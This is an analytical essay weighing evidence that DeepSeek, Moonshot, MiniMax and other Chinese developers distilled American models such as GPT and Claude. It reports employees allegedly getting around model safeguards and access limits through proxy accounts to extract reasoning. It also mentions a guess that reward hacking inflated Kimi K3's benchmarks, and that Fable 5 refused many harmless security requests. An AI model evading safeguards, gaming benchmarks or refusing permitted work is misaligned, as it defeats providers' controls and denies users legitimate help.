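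Cursor's launch post for Composer 2, dated March 19, 2026, did not mention Kimi. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* reports that a Cursor co-founder later called this "a miss". Rush has since named Kimi K2.5 as the base in *A technical report on Composer 2*, on Cursor's own site, and thanked the team behind it. Moonshot welcomed the launch in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026) and described Cursor's access as part of an authorized commercial partnership.

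Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery* cites a Cursor vice president as saying that about a quarter of the compute in the finished model came from the Kimi base. If so, Cursor used about three times as much compute on its own training as Moonshot used to train the base, and starting from Kimi saved Cursor only about a quarter of the total. But Cursor also avoided the experiments Moonshot ran to develop Kimi. If Moonshot's ratio of experiments to final runs was like MiniMax's or Zhipu's, those experiments used three to seven times as much compute as training the base.

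*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor used the same base for Composer 2.5, which came third on an independent index of coding agents. A specialist company can apparently come close to the leading models in its own field without pretraining a model from scratch.

Thinking Machines borrowed designs and data from other models for Inkling. It did its own pretraining, on 45 trillion tokens, but the way Inkling divides work among its specialized parts, or "experts", largely follows DeepSeek-V3. Before reinforcement learning, Thinking Machines ran a first round of supervised fine-tuning on text generated by open-weight models, including Kimi K2.5. This round used a small fraction of the compute, and most of the rest of post-training was reinforcement learning.

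Inkling scored about the same as Kimi K2.5 on GPQA Diamond (87.2% versus 87.9%) and well above it on Terminal-Bench (63.8% versus 51.3%), which tests agents that work through a command line. So Kimi's text did not limit Inkling to Kimi's level. But Inkling was still well behind Claude Fable 5 (84.6%) and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 (82.7%) on Terminal-Bench.

Neither Cursor nor Thinking Machines has computing power on the scale of OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, so their models don't show that the leaders gain from Chinese work. The public evidence about the leaders is thinner. Amodei writes that Anthropic took notice when DeepSeek's V3 came out, and he praises its use of mixture of experts and its handling of the key-value cache, the memory a model keeps of earlier tokens. He expected both American and Chinese companies to apply these innovations soon, unless the Americans had already discovered them.

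That was a prediction, and Amodei also insisted that American companies would cut their costs through their own progress rather than by copying DeepSeek. But anyone can read DeepSeek's papers, and a leader that adopts one of their methods can use it on many more chips. Amodei expects companies to use such savings to train better models for the same money, so a follower would still have to catch up with improving models even when the leader copies the follower's methods.

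## Did DeepSeek train on American models' outputs?

DeepSeek probably trained on some output from American models. There is fairly good evidence that it did and that doing so broke the providers' terms of use, though much of that evidence is unpublished. People often confuse these claims with a third, that R1 would not have been possible without that output, but the evidence for this is weak.

### The accusations of January 2025

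DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025. Eight days later David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, told Fox News there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, but he did not describe the evidence.

Some of the evidence may have come from Microsoft, then OpenAI's largest investor. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025) cites unnamed sources who said that in the fall of 2024, Microsoft's security researchers saw people they believed might be linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. Bloomberg calls this "exfiltrating", but it need not have involved a break-in, because an API sends its output to any customer who requests it. The suspected offense was breaking OpenAI's terms of service or getting around its limits on how much data a customer can obtain.

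OpenAI was more cautious than Sacks. In a statement printed in Semafor's *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of training competitor on its model* (2025), it said it was reviewing "indications that DeepSeek may have inappropriately distilled our models". It told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation and suspected DeepSeek, according to Report's *OpenAI says it has evidence China's DeepSeek used its model* (2025). OpenAI declined to give Nolan details, but said it had worked with Microsoft to identify distillation attempts and had closed the accounts involved. Nolan notes in *DeepSeek used OpenAI's model to train its competitor using 'distillation'* (2025) that OpenAI might struggle to prove what DeepSeek had done without seeing DeepSeek's internal data.

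### What OpenAI told Congress

In an April 2025 report on DeepSeek, the House Select Committee on China found it "highly likely" that the company had used unlawful distillation (quoted in Mahmood 2026, *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*). Its main evidence came from American AI companies, whose leaders told the committee they had high confidence in the accusation. The committee said DeepSeek's staff had used aliases and bought dozens of accounts through a network of international banking channels.

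OpenAI made more specific accusations in a letter to the committee. It said DeepSeek employees had got around safeguards in OpenAI's models to extract their reasoning, and had used the models to grade answers and to filter and rewrite training data. It also said that some of R1's phrasing and reasoning structure matched that of OpenAI's models. The committee quoted part of the letter and kept the rest on file, so outsiders cannot check the records behind it.

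The committee's leaders announced the report in two slightly different press releases. *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (House Select Committee on China, 2025) states as fact that DeepSeek used unlawfully obtained training material, while *Krishnamoorthi, Moolenaar Release Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2025) calls it likely. The Democrats' wording is closer to the report's own finding.

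### DeepSeek's reply

DeepSeek gave its fullest answer in September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. In documents released with the paper, DeepSeek's researchers said R1's success did not depend on training on rivals' output, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

In the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), DeepSeek says it trained V3-Base, the pretrained model from which it built R1, only on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data. But it noticed that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and concedes that V3-Base may have learned from them indirectly. It also says it did not intentionally add OpenAI's output during the "cooldown", the last part of pretraining.

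DeepSeek says V3-Base trained on some of OpenAI's output, but denies including it on purpose. This kind of contamination is hard to avoid. Microsoft, for example, had to make a deliberate effort to remove AI-written pages from the training data for MAI-Thinking-1.

*DeepSeek-R1* also reports that R1's first reasoning examples came from R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning alone, which wrote several traces for each of thousands of prompts. Researchers kept the readable traces that ended in correct answers. Human annotators rewrote some in a more conversational style, a language model rewrote others using these as a pattern, and people checked the results. DeepSeek used its own V3 to tidy the reasoning and translate traces that mixed languages. If this account is complete, no American model wrote the examples.

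Mahmood told the same House committee in April 2026 that DeepSeek had probably used a few accounts to collect a few thousand samples, citing the R1 paper. The paper describes thousands of examples but attributes them to R1-Zero.

DeepSeek's statement about web pages and e-books covers only pretraining. DeepSeek also reused some of V3's supervised fine-tuning data to train R1 on writing and general questions. According to DeepSeek's V3 report, an older DeepSeek model, V2.5, generated those general examples and people checked the answers. That leaves open what V2.5 was trained on. Outsiders can't verify any of this without the training data. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a university center that rates AI developers on openness, gives DeepSeek a score of zero for disclosing how it acquires data.

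### New accusations in 2026

On February 12, 2026, OpenAI sent the House committee a memo titled "Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI". It accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American developers' work, according to a Reuters story in The News. The memo described accounts linked to DeepSeek employees who were getting around OpenAI's access restrictions. They reached the models through intermediary services that hid the source of their requests, Tech Digest reports. The employees had also written code to automatically collect outputs for distillation, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*.

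Eleven days later Anthropic published its own findings, which included more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude that it attributed to DeepSeek. The accounts involved sent requests in a synchronized pattern and shared payment methods, and Anthropic used request metadata to trace them to specific DeepSeek researchers. The accounts asked Claude for reasoning and grades, and also for censorship-safe versions of questions about dissidents and Chinese party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted to train its own models to steer conversations away from these subjects.

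Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes an April memo in which White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused mostly China-based actors of using proxy accounts to copy American models. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI named DeepSeek and five other companies in their joint advisory. They called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' model development and said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. According to the agencies, DeepSeek's campaign began by late 2024 and produced training data for both V3 and R1.

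### Which versions of V3 and R1 could the agencies mean?

The agencies list 12 American models that they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. Most of these models did not exist when DeepSeek released the original V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. The table compares ten of them with DeepSeek's later releases.

| Model on the agencies' list | Release | Earliest version of V3 or R1 it could have taught |
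|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Original V3, December 2024 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Original V3, December 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | V3 update, March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | April 2025 | R1 update, May 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | April 2025 | R1 update, May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | R1 update, six days later |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
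| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | V3.1, about two weeks later |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | V3.1, two weeks later |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | V3.2, December 2025 |

The other two are "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", which are not names of OpenAI products. The first could be GPT-4o mini, from July 2024, or GPT-4.1 mini, from April 2025. The second is probably GPT-4.1 nano, also from April 2025.

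At least three models on the list came out after the period the agencies give, so either the dates or the list must be wrong. Elsewhere, the advisory dates Alibaba's use of GPT-5 to late 2025 and StepFun's use of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to late 2025 or early 2026, which fits those models' release dates. The simplest explanation is that the agencies use "V3" and "R1" for all the later versions too, and that the list covers a longer period than they state.

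For the original R1, the only possible teachers on the list are GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps GPT-4o mini, none of which is a reasoning model. OpenAI's o1, the obvious teacher for R1, isn't on the list, so the list doesn't support the popular story that R1 is a copy of o1. But the agencies may have left o1 out for reasons of their own, and OpenAI told Congress that DeepSeek had extracted reasoning from its models.

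The skills the agencies list don't fit that story well either. The agencies say in general terms that DeepSeek wanted reasoning abilities, but their specific examples include legal work, creative writing, question answering, coaching and agentic functions, while R1 became famous for mathematics and programming. Most of the listed skills resemble the 200,000 general examples in R1's SFT data more than the 600,000 reasoning examples.

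### What account records can show

Account records are the best evidence that DeepSeek collected American models' outputs. A provider can see every prompt and answer, and when each request arrived, where it came from and who paid for it. A single clue may be misleading, since unrelated customers can share an internet address. But unrelated accounts are much less likely to share payment methods, send similar prompts at coordinated times and carry data that points to the same researchers.

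Proxy services that resell access make attribution harder. Anthropic describes one network that had more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts and mixed distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. A provider could blame a developer for requests that someone else sent, or miss some that the developer did send. Anthropic says it has high confidence in its attributions and that other companies saw some of the same activity.

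A provider's records end when an answer leaves its servers, so they can't show whether DeepSeek trained on the answer, used it to test a model or threw it away. The prompts provide some clues. A developer might ask a rival's model a math question for many reasons, but asking it to reconstruct the reasoning behind thousands of finished answers has few uses besides producing training data.

Only the companies and the officials they inform can see these records, and the companies have an interest in the outcome. Anthropic uses its findings to argue for chip export controls, and OpenAI competes directly with DeepSeek. That is a reason to make more of the evidence public, but the basic accusation would be false only if OpenAI and Anthropic were both wrong about their own customers.

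### Models that call themselves ChatGPT

V3 often called itself ChatGPT. Mahmood takes this as a sign of large-scale distillation, but a model can also learn the wrong name from web pages unless its developer trains it to give the right one. A model has no direct knowledge of its own name, so it completes a sentence such as "I am an AI model called" with whatever its training makes likely. By 2024, the web contained many conversations in which the assistant was ChatGPT.

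A model calling itself ChatGPT is weak evidence of deliberate distillation, because it could have picked up the mistake from ChatGPT answers on the web. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a model trained directly on ChatGPT's answers has a 90% chance of sometimes calling itself ChatGPT, and a model that has only seen such answers on the web has a 60% chance. Someone who began with even odds on direct training should raise the probability to only 60% after seeing the mistake.

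A model's mistake about its own name is also almost no evidence of how much it trained on a rival's outputs, since a fairly small number of examples can teach it a name. A model may even call itself Claude only because its training data included text about Claude. A careful developer can prevent the mistake by deleting answers in which the teacher names its maker, as the Olmo 3 team did, so a model that always gets its own name right may still have learned from a rival.

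### Comparing words and phrases

Researchers can also give several models the same prompts and compare how often each one uses particular words and phrases. In mid-2025 the developer Sam Paech used this method to argue that DeepSeek had trained its May update of R1 on Gemini's output, because the update tended to use words similar to those of Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI's remark to Congress about R1's phrase patterns is the same sort of evidence.

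Similar habits can have other causes. Two models may have been trained on the same AI-written web pages or on the outputs of the same third model. Reinforcement learning can also produce distinctive phrases without a teacher model. During R1-Zero's training, the word "wait" suddenly became much more common when the model rechecked its work. Comparing the finished models can't show which developer borrowed from the other, though release dates sometimes can.

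A student model that picked up its style from a teacher may have picked up little else. Gudibande and colleagues found this with models they trained on ChatGPT's answers.

OpenAI could run a stronger test because R1's parameters are public. It could calculate the probability that R1 assigns to each token in answers sent only to the suspicious accounts, then compare the results with those for similar answers sent to other customers. If the probabilities were much higher for the first group, ordinary web text would be an unlikely explanation. The test might miss answers that DeepSeek rewrote before training, and it couldn't detect whether DeepSeek used OpenAI's models as graders.

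### Did DeepSeek break the rules?

If the account records are accurate, DeepSeek's employees almost certainly broke the terms of use. OpenAI's terms in December 2024 prohibited customers from using its output to develop competing models and from extracting data automatically. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so reaching it through a proxy broke its regional restrictions regardless of how DeepSeek used the answers.

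A company does not break a customer agreement by training on web pages that happen to contain ChatGPT answers other people requested and posted. The accusation that DeepSeek breached an agreement therefore depends on what its employees did with their accounts. The name the model gives itself and its choice of words cannot show what they did.

The House committee went further and called the distillation "unlawful". Whether model outputs count as trade secrets is an open legal question, according to a Just Security article that supports sanctions against the Chinese companies. The article suggests that charges of unauthorized computer access might fit better, because the developers used fraudulent accounts. It also cites May 2025 testimony in which Benjamin Jensen, of the think tank CSIS, asked Congress to criminalize deliberate distillation that breaches terms of service.

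### How much could distillation explain?

Lambert and the American agencies disagree about how much DeepSeek gained. In Interconnects, Lambert predicts that the 150,000 exchanges with Claude would have a negligible effect on V4, and guesses that a small team at DeepSeek made them without much of the company knowing. The agencies infer from the "sheer scale" of the campaigns that distillation is central to all six companies' work.

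The agencies report billions of tokens for all six companies together, which is a small amount for model training. Even if DeepSeek alone had taken 10 billion tokens, that would be about half the size of Olmo 3's SFT data and less than 0.1% of V3's pretraining data.

But a small amount of text can have a large effect. Training on only 920 of R1's traces more than tripled one Qwen model's score on the 2024 AIME. The Claude exchanges would equal about a fifth of the 800,000 examples in R1's SFT data, so Lambert can't dismiss them on their number alone. His argument is more convincing for a developer that already has a good reasoning model, as DeepSeek has had since January 2025, because each new example improves such a model less. Anthropic has not said when the exchanges took place, so we can't tell from them whether the original R1 was trained on Claude's outputs.

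R1-Zero is the main reason to doubt that R1 needed OpenAI's reasoning traces. Trained without any example traces, it scored within two points of the finished R1 on the 2024 AIME. If DeepSeek described R1-Zero's training honestly, o1's traces can explain very little of R1's mathematical ability. Microsoft's later success with MAI-Thinking-1 makes DeepSeek's account easier to believe.

R1-Zero may have benefited indirectly from OpenAI's models, because it started from V3-Base, whose training data included OpenAI's answers from the web. DeepSeek says that V3-Base's mathematical and programming data contained a large amount of reasoning, which helped the model produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to build on. Some of that reasoning may have come from GPT-4, but very little can have come from o1, because OpenAI released o1-preview only in September 2024 and hid its full reasoning.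 Pretraining V3 took about eight weeks on roughly 2,000 chips, so DeepSeek must have started by about the end of October to release the model in late December.

OpenAI's models could still have helped in other ways. If DeepSeek used them to grade answers and filter data, as OpenAI told Congress, it may have saved time and avoided some failed experiments. OpenAI's models may also have improved R1's writing and general answers, where reinforcement learning with automatic checks is less useful. But DeepSeek could have got much of the same help from open-weight models or its own.

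Mahmood argues that Chinese models have stayed a few months behind American ones too consistently for independent innovation to be likely. Distillation could produce a steady lag, but so could a steady shortage of chips, even for a lab that copied nothing.

Distillation may explain more of DeepSeek's later models than of the original R1. From February 2025, DeepSeek could train on outputs from Claude 3.7 and then Gemini 2.5 Pro, both of which can write out long reasoning. Most of the models on the agencies' list date from that year. DeepSeek's statements in *Nature* concern only the original R1 and V3-Base, so they don't address accusations about later versions.

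## How much do Moonshot, MiniMax and other Chinese developers owe to distillation?

If Anthropic's records are right, Moonshot and MiniMax collected enough of Claude's output to noticeably improve their models' coding and tool use. Nobody has published a measurement of how much they gained. The sharpest dispute is over Moonshot's Kimi K3, which the US government says Moonshot distilled from Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 came out so late that K3 probably gained more from earlier Claude models, and Moonshot also put a great deal of compute and research into K3.

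### Anthropic's disclosure of February 2026

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic disclosed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, attributing over 13 million of them to MiniMax and over 3.4 million to Moonshot.

MiniMax wanted Claude's skill at agentic coding and at using and coordinating tools. Moonshot had broader interests, including data analysis, computer vision and agents that operate a computer. Later, it also tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. Anthropic identified Moonshot from request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff. It confirmed MiniMax's identity partly by comparing the timing of the requests with the company's public product roadmap.

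Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. MiniMax must have had its prompts and software ready, and evidently thought the newest teacher was worth switching to. It may have been wrong, since the Olmo and OpenThoughts teams have often trained better students with weaker teachers.

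There are fewer training examples than exchanges, because an agent may need dozens of exchanges to finish one task. At 50 exchanges per task, an invented but reasonable figure, MiniMax would have recorded about 260,000 tasks and Moonshot about 68,000. That is still a lot compared with the 2,322 trajectories that improved Lù and Reddy's small web agent by ten points, though a model that was already a good agent would gain less from each trajectory.

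Anthropic says the Chinese developers' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities they extracted from American models. Only the developers could measure how large that part is, because it would require training the same model with and without Claude's output.

### The agencies' wider accusations

In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI also accused Alibaba, StepFun and Zhipu. The table gives the agencies' claims about four of the companies.

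| Developer | Period | Teachers include | What the developer wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | From mid-2025 or earlier | Claude Fable 5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Software engineering, mathematics, help with SFT and reinforcement learning |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | Reasoning traces and software engineering for its M2 model |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Several Claude models, GPT-5 | Software engineering, customer-service dialogue, image and character creation |
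| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 | Coding and agentic skills for its Step 4 model |

According to the agencies, Zhipu had distilled billions of tokens of data from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. Anthropic had accused Alibaba of distillation earlier that year. CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* reports that Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges in six weeks to Alibaba, far more than it had attributed to MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek together.

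The agencies published no account records for these claims, and their lists contain some odd entries. Moonshot's 18 supposed teachers include GPT-3, a 2020 model that would make a very poor teacher for a modern agent. They also include gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI lets anyone download, and one Google image model listed twice, under its official name and its nickname, Nano Banana. The agencies accuse MiniMax of using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to write and revise its internal software. This could have made MiniMax's engineers faster, but it isn't distillation unless MiniMax trained on the results.

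None of this disproves the central accusation, and Anthropic's findings support it for several of the companies. But a list of teacher models is not enough to determine how much each one contributed.

### Was Fable 5 available in time to teach Kimi K3?

On July 22, six days after Moonshot released K3, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote in a post, "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" (quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI*, 2026). He did not explain how the government got this information, and Moonshot did not answer CyberScoop's request for comment before publication. The agencies repeated the claim in September, saying Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3, but they did not say when or how much.

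The dates matter because Fable 5 was new and was unavailable for much of the time before K3's release. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the US government placed export controls on the model three days after its launch. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Early in the year | Reported cutoff of K3's training data |
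| February 23 | Anthropic reports Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges with Claude |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 |
| June 12 | Anthropic suspends Fable 5 for all users |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores access |
| July 16 | Moonshot releases K3 |

Customers could therefore use Fable 5 for about 18 of the 37 days before K3's release. If the reported cutoff is right, Fable's output came too late for K3's pretraining and could only have been used in post-training, where much work follows the first round of supervised fine-tuning. Lambert concludes from the timeline that Fable 5 probably had no impact on K3 as a teacher.

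Moonshot could have collected the data quickly. At the rate Anthropic reported for Alibaba, about 690,000 exchanges a day, it could have made two million in the three days before the suspension, and MiniMax's quick switch suggests that a prepared company could start almost at once. Moonshot would then have had just under five weeks to run SFT on the data, do the reinforcement learning, and test and launch the model, which seems very tight for a model of K3's size. A short extra round of SFT near the end, or some grading by Fable, would have been easier to fit in, and outsiders can't rule out either without the dates of K3's training stages.

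The timing of K3's training is much more consistent with distillation from earlier Claude models than from Fable. Moonshot had made its 3.4 million exchanges with Claude by late February, early enough for the data to go into K3's main post-training. K3 could therefore have benefited from earlier Claude models even if Kratsios is right that Moonshot collected Fable's output and Lambert is right that Fable's output hardly affected K3.

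### Traces of Claude in K3

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, disagrees with Lambert about Fable. In *On Kimi K3*, he says he thinks distillation from Claude is clearly part of the explanation for K3, though nowhere near all of it, and that much of that distillation was probably from Fable.

Mowshowitz quotes three users who saw similarities between K3 and Claude. One found that K3 called itself Claude about one time in ten. Another noticed that K3's reasoning often ended with decisions about formatting, as Claude's does. A third reported that K3, like Claude, gave lower odds of an AI bubble bursting when the question involved investing in Anthropic. The mistaken name is weak evidence, as it was in DeepSeek's case. The reasoning pattern is somewhat better evidence, since web pages contain far more of Claude's answers than of its reasoning. But all three signs could come from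 any recent Claude model, so they aren't evidence for Fable in particular.

*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, which beat the previous best open-weight model (24%) but was well behind the closed frontier. In a long cyberattack scenario, K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts, while the leading American models reached step 28.5 on average and the strongest finished six or seven times in ten. The testers had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get the same performance.

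The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) suggests that K3's weakness in cybersecurity and mathematics could be a sign of distillation. This is plausible for cybersecurity, because Anthropic set Fable 5's safeguards to block even many harmless security requests. A model trained on Fable's answers would therefore see few examples of security work. But Moonshot might instead have left security tasks out of its own training data, which would produce the same weakness.

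K3's weakness in mathematics doesn't fit the theory well. Fable's cybersecurity safeguards shouldn't make it refuse ordinary mathematics problems, and the agencies list mathematics among the skills Moonshot took. Yet scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, points out that K3 still trailed GPT-5.2-Pro, then seven months old, on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems. A simpler explanation for both weaknesses is that Moonshot concentrated on coding and agents.

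K3's overall performance doesn't require a special explanation either. According to Mowshowitz, its preliminary score on Epoch AI's general capability index was exactly on the trend line for earlier Chinese models. If Fable had given K3 a large boost, one might expect it to score above the line. Output from older teacher models may have helped Chinese developers follow that trend in the first place, but K3's score can't show whether it did.

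### What else went into K3

K3 is also a very large model. Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), gives it 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters, so K3 needs about 2.8 times as much training compute per token. Even if K3 trained on no more text than V3 did, the calculation is:

6 × 104 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 9.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

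On H800 chips running at a quarter of their peak speed, this would take about 10 million chip-hours and cost roughly $21 million at $2 per chip-hour. Many recent models train on far more text. Supervised fine-tuning on 10 billion tokens of a teacher's output would add less than 0.1% to K3's training compute. Distilling from Claude could have improved K3, but it could not have replaced K3's pretraining run.

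Kratsios also accused Moonshot of training its models on servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, either newly acquired or used through Thailand. American export controls are meant to keep chips of this class from Chinese developers. If Moonshot had many of them, distillation would explain less of K3's quality. Both of the government's accusations could be true, but each weakens the other as an explanation of how K3 got so good.

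Post-training also took a lot of work. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, from the newsletter genaiassembling, describes nine teacher models that Moonshot built itself, one for each combination of three fields (general tasks, agentic work and coding) and three levels of reasoning effort. Moonshot then distilled all nine into the final K3. K3's immediate teachers were therefore Moonshot's own models, but Moonshot could have used Claude's output earlier, when it prepared those teachers.

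Moonshot also created 51.2 million sandboxes for reinforcement learning and evaluation. These are isolated virtual machines in which an agent can act, and Claude's answers could not have replaced them.

Moonshot also improved its methods. It reports that K3 gets about 2.5 times as much from a given amount of compute as its predecessor, K2, mainly through changes to the model's design and better training data. Some of the design is fast-following, based on published research rather than closed American models. K3 uses DeepSeek's memory-saving form of attention in a quarter of its attention layers and refines DeepSeek's method of sharing work among experts. The other attention layers use a less demanding form of attention related to academic work from late 2024, as Lambert explains in Interconnects' *Kimi K3*.

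The figure of 2.5 includes the gain from better data, some of which could have been distilled from Claude, so it doesn't separate the effect of Moonshot's own ideas from that of distillation. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* notes that Moonshot released the model's weights and much of the code but not the training datasets, so outsiders can't check how much of the data was distilled.

### Estimates of Claude's contribution

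Lambert wrote in July that distillation from closed American models contributed to K3 "at most to a relatively small degree". He knows the field well, but he may be sympathetic to Moonshot because he has built open models and admires the Moonshot team he visited. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, doesn't think distillation can explain away K3's performance either. His opinion carries more weight because OpenAI competes with Moonshot and has accused a Chinese developer of distillation.

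The researcher Gavin Leech, whom Mowshowitz quotes, gives the most detailed estimate. He guesses that distillation from Claude accounts for 15% of K3's unusually large benchmark gains. Of those 15 points, only 3 come from imitating Claude's output, while 5 come from synthetic data that frontier models graded and 7 from using frontier models as judges in rejection sampling. Leech attributes more to tuning for benchmarks (25%) and to cheating and reward hacking (20%). These are guesses about benchmark scores, so the share of K3's real ability that came from Claude could be higher or lower.

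Leech's breakdown is useful even if the numbers are wrong. If most of Claude's help came from grading and selection, K3 could have benefited a good deal from Claude without having trained on much of its text, and comparing the two models' wording would not reveal that benefit.

OpenAI was more cautious about its own models than the government was about Fable. Its co-founder Greg Brockman said in July that it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from GPT systems, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*.

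### Do independent companies distill because they lack data?

An essay in the newsletter Interconnected suggests that Anthropic's February report named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax because they are independent companies with no other businesses to supply training data. Large technology groups such as Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Xiaomi can draw on data from their other businesses, much as Google can use YouTube. Independent developers can't easily buy data either, because China has no equivalent of the American companies that pay software engineers and consultants to write and check it. One Chinese team told the essay's author that it had tried local vendors and found their work poor.

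On this view, distillation makes up for a shortage of data more than a shortage of chips. It may do both, since a developer with enough chips could generate and filter more of its own data. But which shortage matters more affects what would happen if distillation stopped. Interconnected expects a temporary setback for the independents and a smaller one for the large groups, because China could build a data industry far more easily than the most advanced chipmaking machines. In July, Lambert reported hearing that such an industry was beginning to emerge.

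Alibaba is the obvious counterexample to this argument. Interconnected wrote that Anthropic hadn't caught the large groups, but Anthropic has since attributed a bigger campaign to Alibaba than to any independent company. A large group may have a great deal of data but not the right kind, since shopping and payment records are probably of little use for teaching a model to debug software. A weaker version of the argument still holds, because five of the six companies in the agencies' advisory are independents, and ByteDance, Tencent and Xiaomi aren't among the six.

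### The main reason or one factor?

Distillation in China extends well beyond the companies that American officials have accused. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, job advertisements and government documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), and found that the practice had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. Companies have developed software to automate it, and specialist workers prepare the training material.

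Several of the examples come from openly published research. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with GPT-4o mini. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in Chinese and English to train Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. In 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in other languages, then refining and scoring it and training smaller Qwen models on it. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the food-delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o's plans to teach a smaller model to coordinate a team of coding agents.

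A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to developers short of computing power because they can pay once for an expensive answer to a hard question, then reuse it in as many training runs as they like.

Reuters' documents are good evidence that Chinese developers and researchers commonly distill American models. They are much weaker evidence about the leading Chinese models, because the published projects are small and many aim to build specialized systems that are cheap to run. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs.

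Reuters' sources disagree about how much distillation has contributed. A US official said Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and neither side offered a way to measure how much each factor contributed.

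It isn't clear how much the gap between Chinese and American developers has narrowed. On an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which gives a lot of weight to agents and short coding tasks, scaling01 found that Chinese developers had improved faster than American ones since about August to October 2025. On Epoch AI's broader index, the Chinese trend was not on course to catch up. Distillation could explain the difference between the two indexes, since the accused companies mainly sought coding and agentic skills. So could reinforcement learning on tasks that resemble the tests, and scaling01 also suggests that catching up is easier than leading. The evidence from K3 suggests that distillation is one factor among several, but it comes from a single model. MiniMax, which had almost four times as many recorded exchanges with Claude as Moonshot, may have depended on Claude more.

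The Chinese government defends distillation as a standard technique. At talks in Chengdu in July 2026, US Commerce Department officials warned Chinese regulators that collecting American models' output could in some cases amount to intellectual property theft. According to a US official, the Chinese side said it was open to acting in cases of theft but made no concrete commitments.

The Chinese government also promotes distillation at home to make AI cheap enough for factories. In January, eight government agencies published a policy package for manufacturing that supports model training, fine-tuning and distillation. The government documents Reuters reviewed contain no instruction to distill American models. The American agencies say the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns, which is a weaker claim than saying it ordered them.

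## Can leading developers stop others from distilling their models?

Leading developers can make distillation slower and more expensive, but they can't stop it while they sell their models' answers to the public. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by 90% to 99%.

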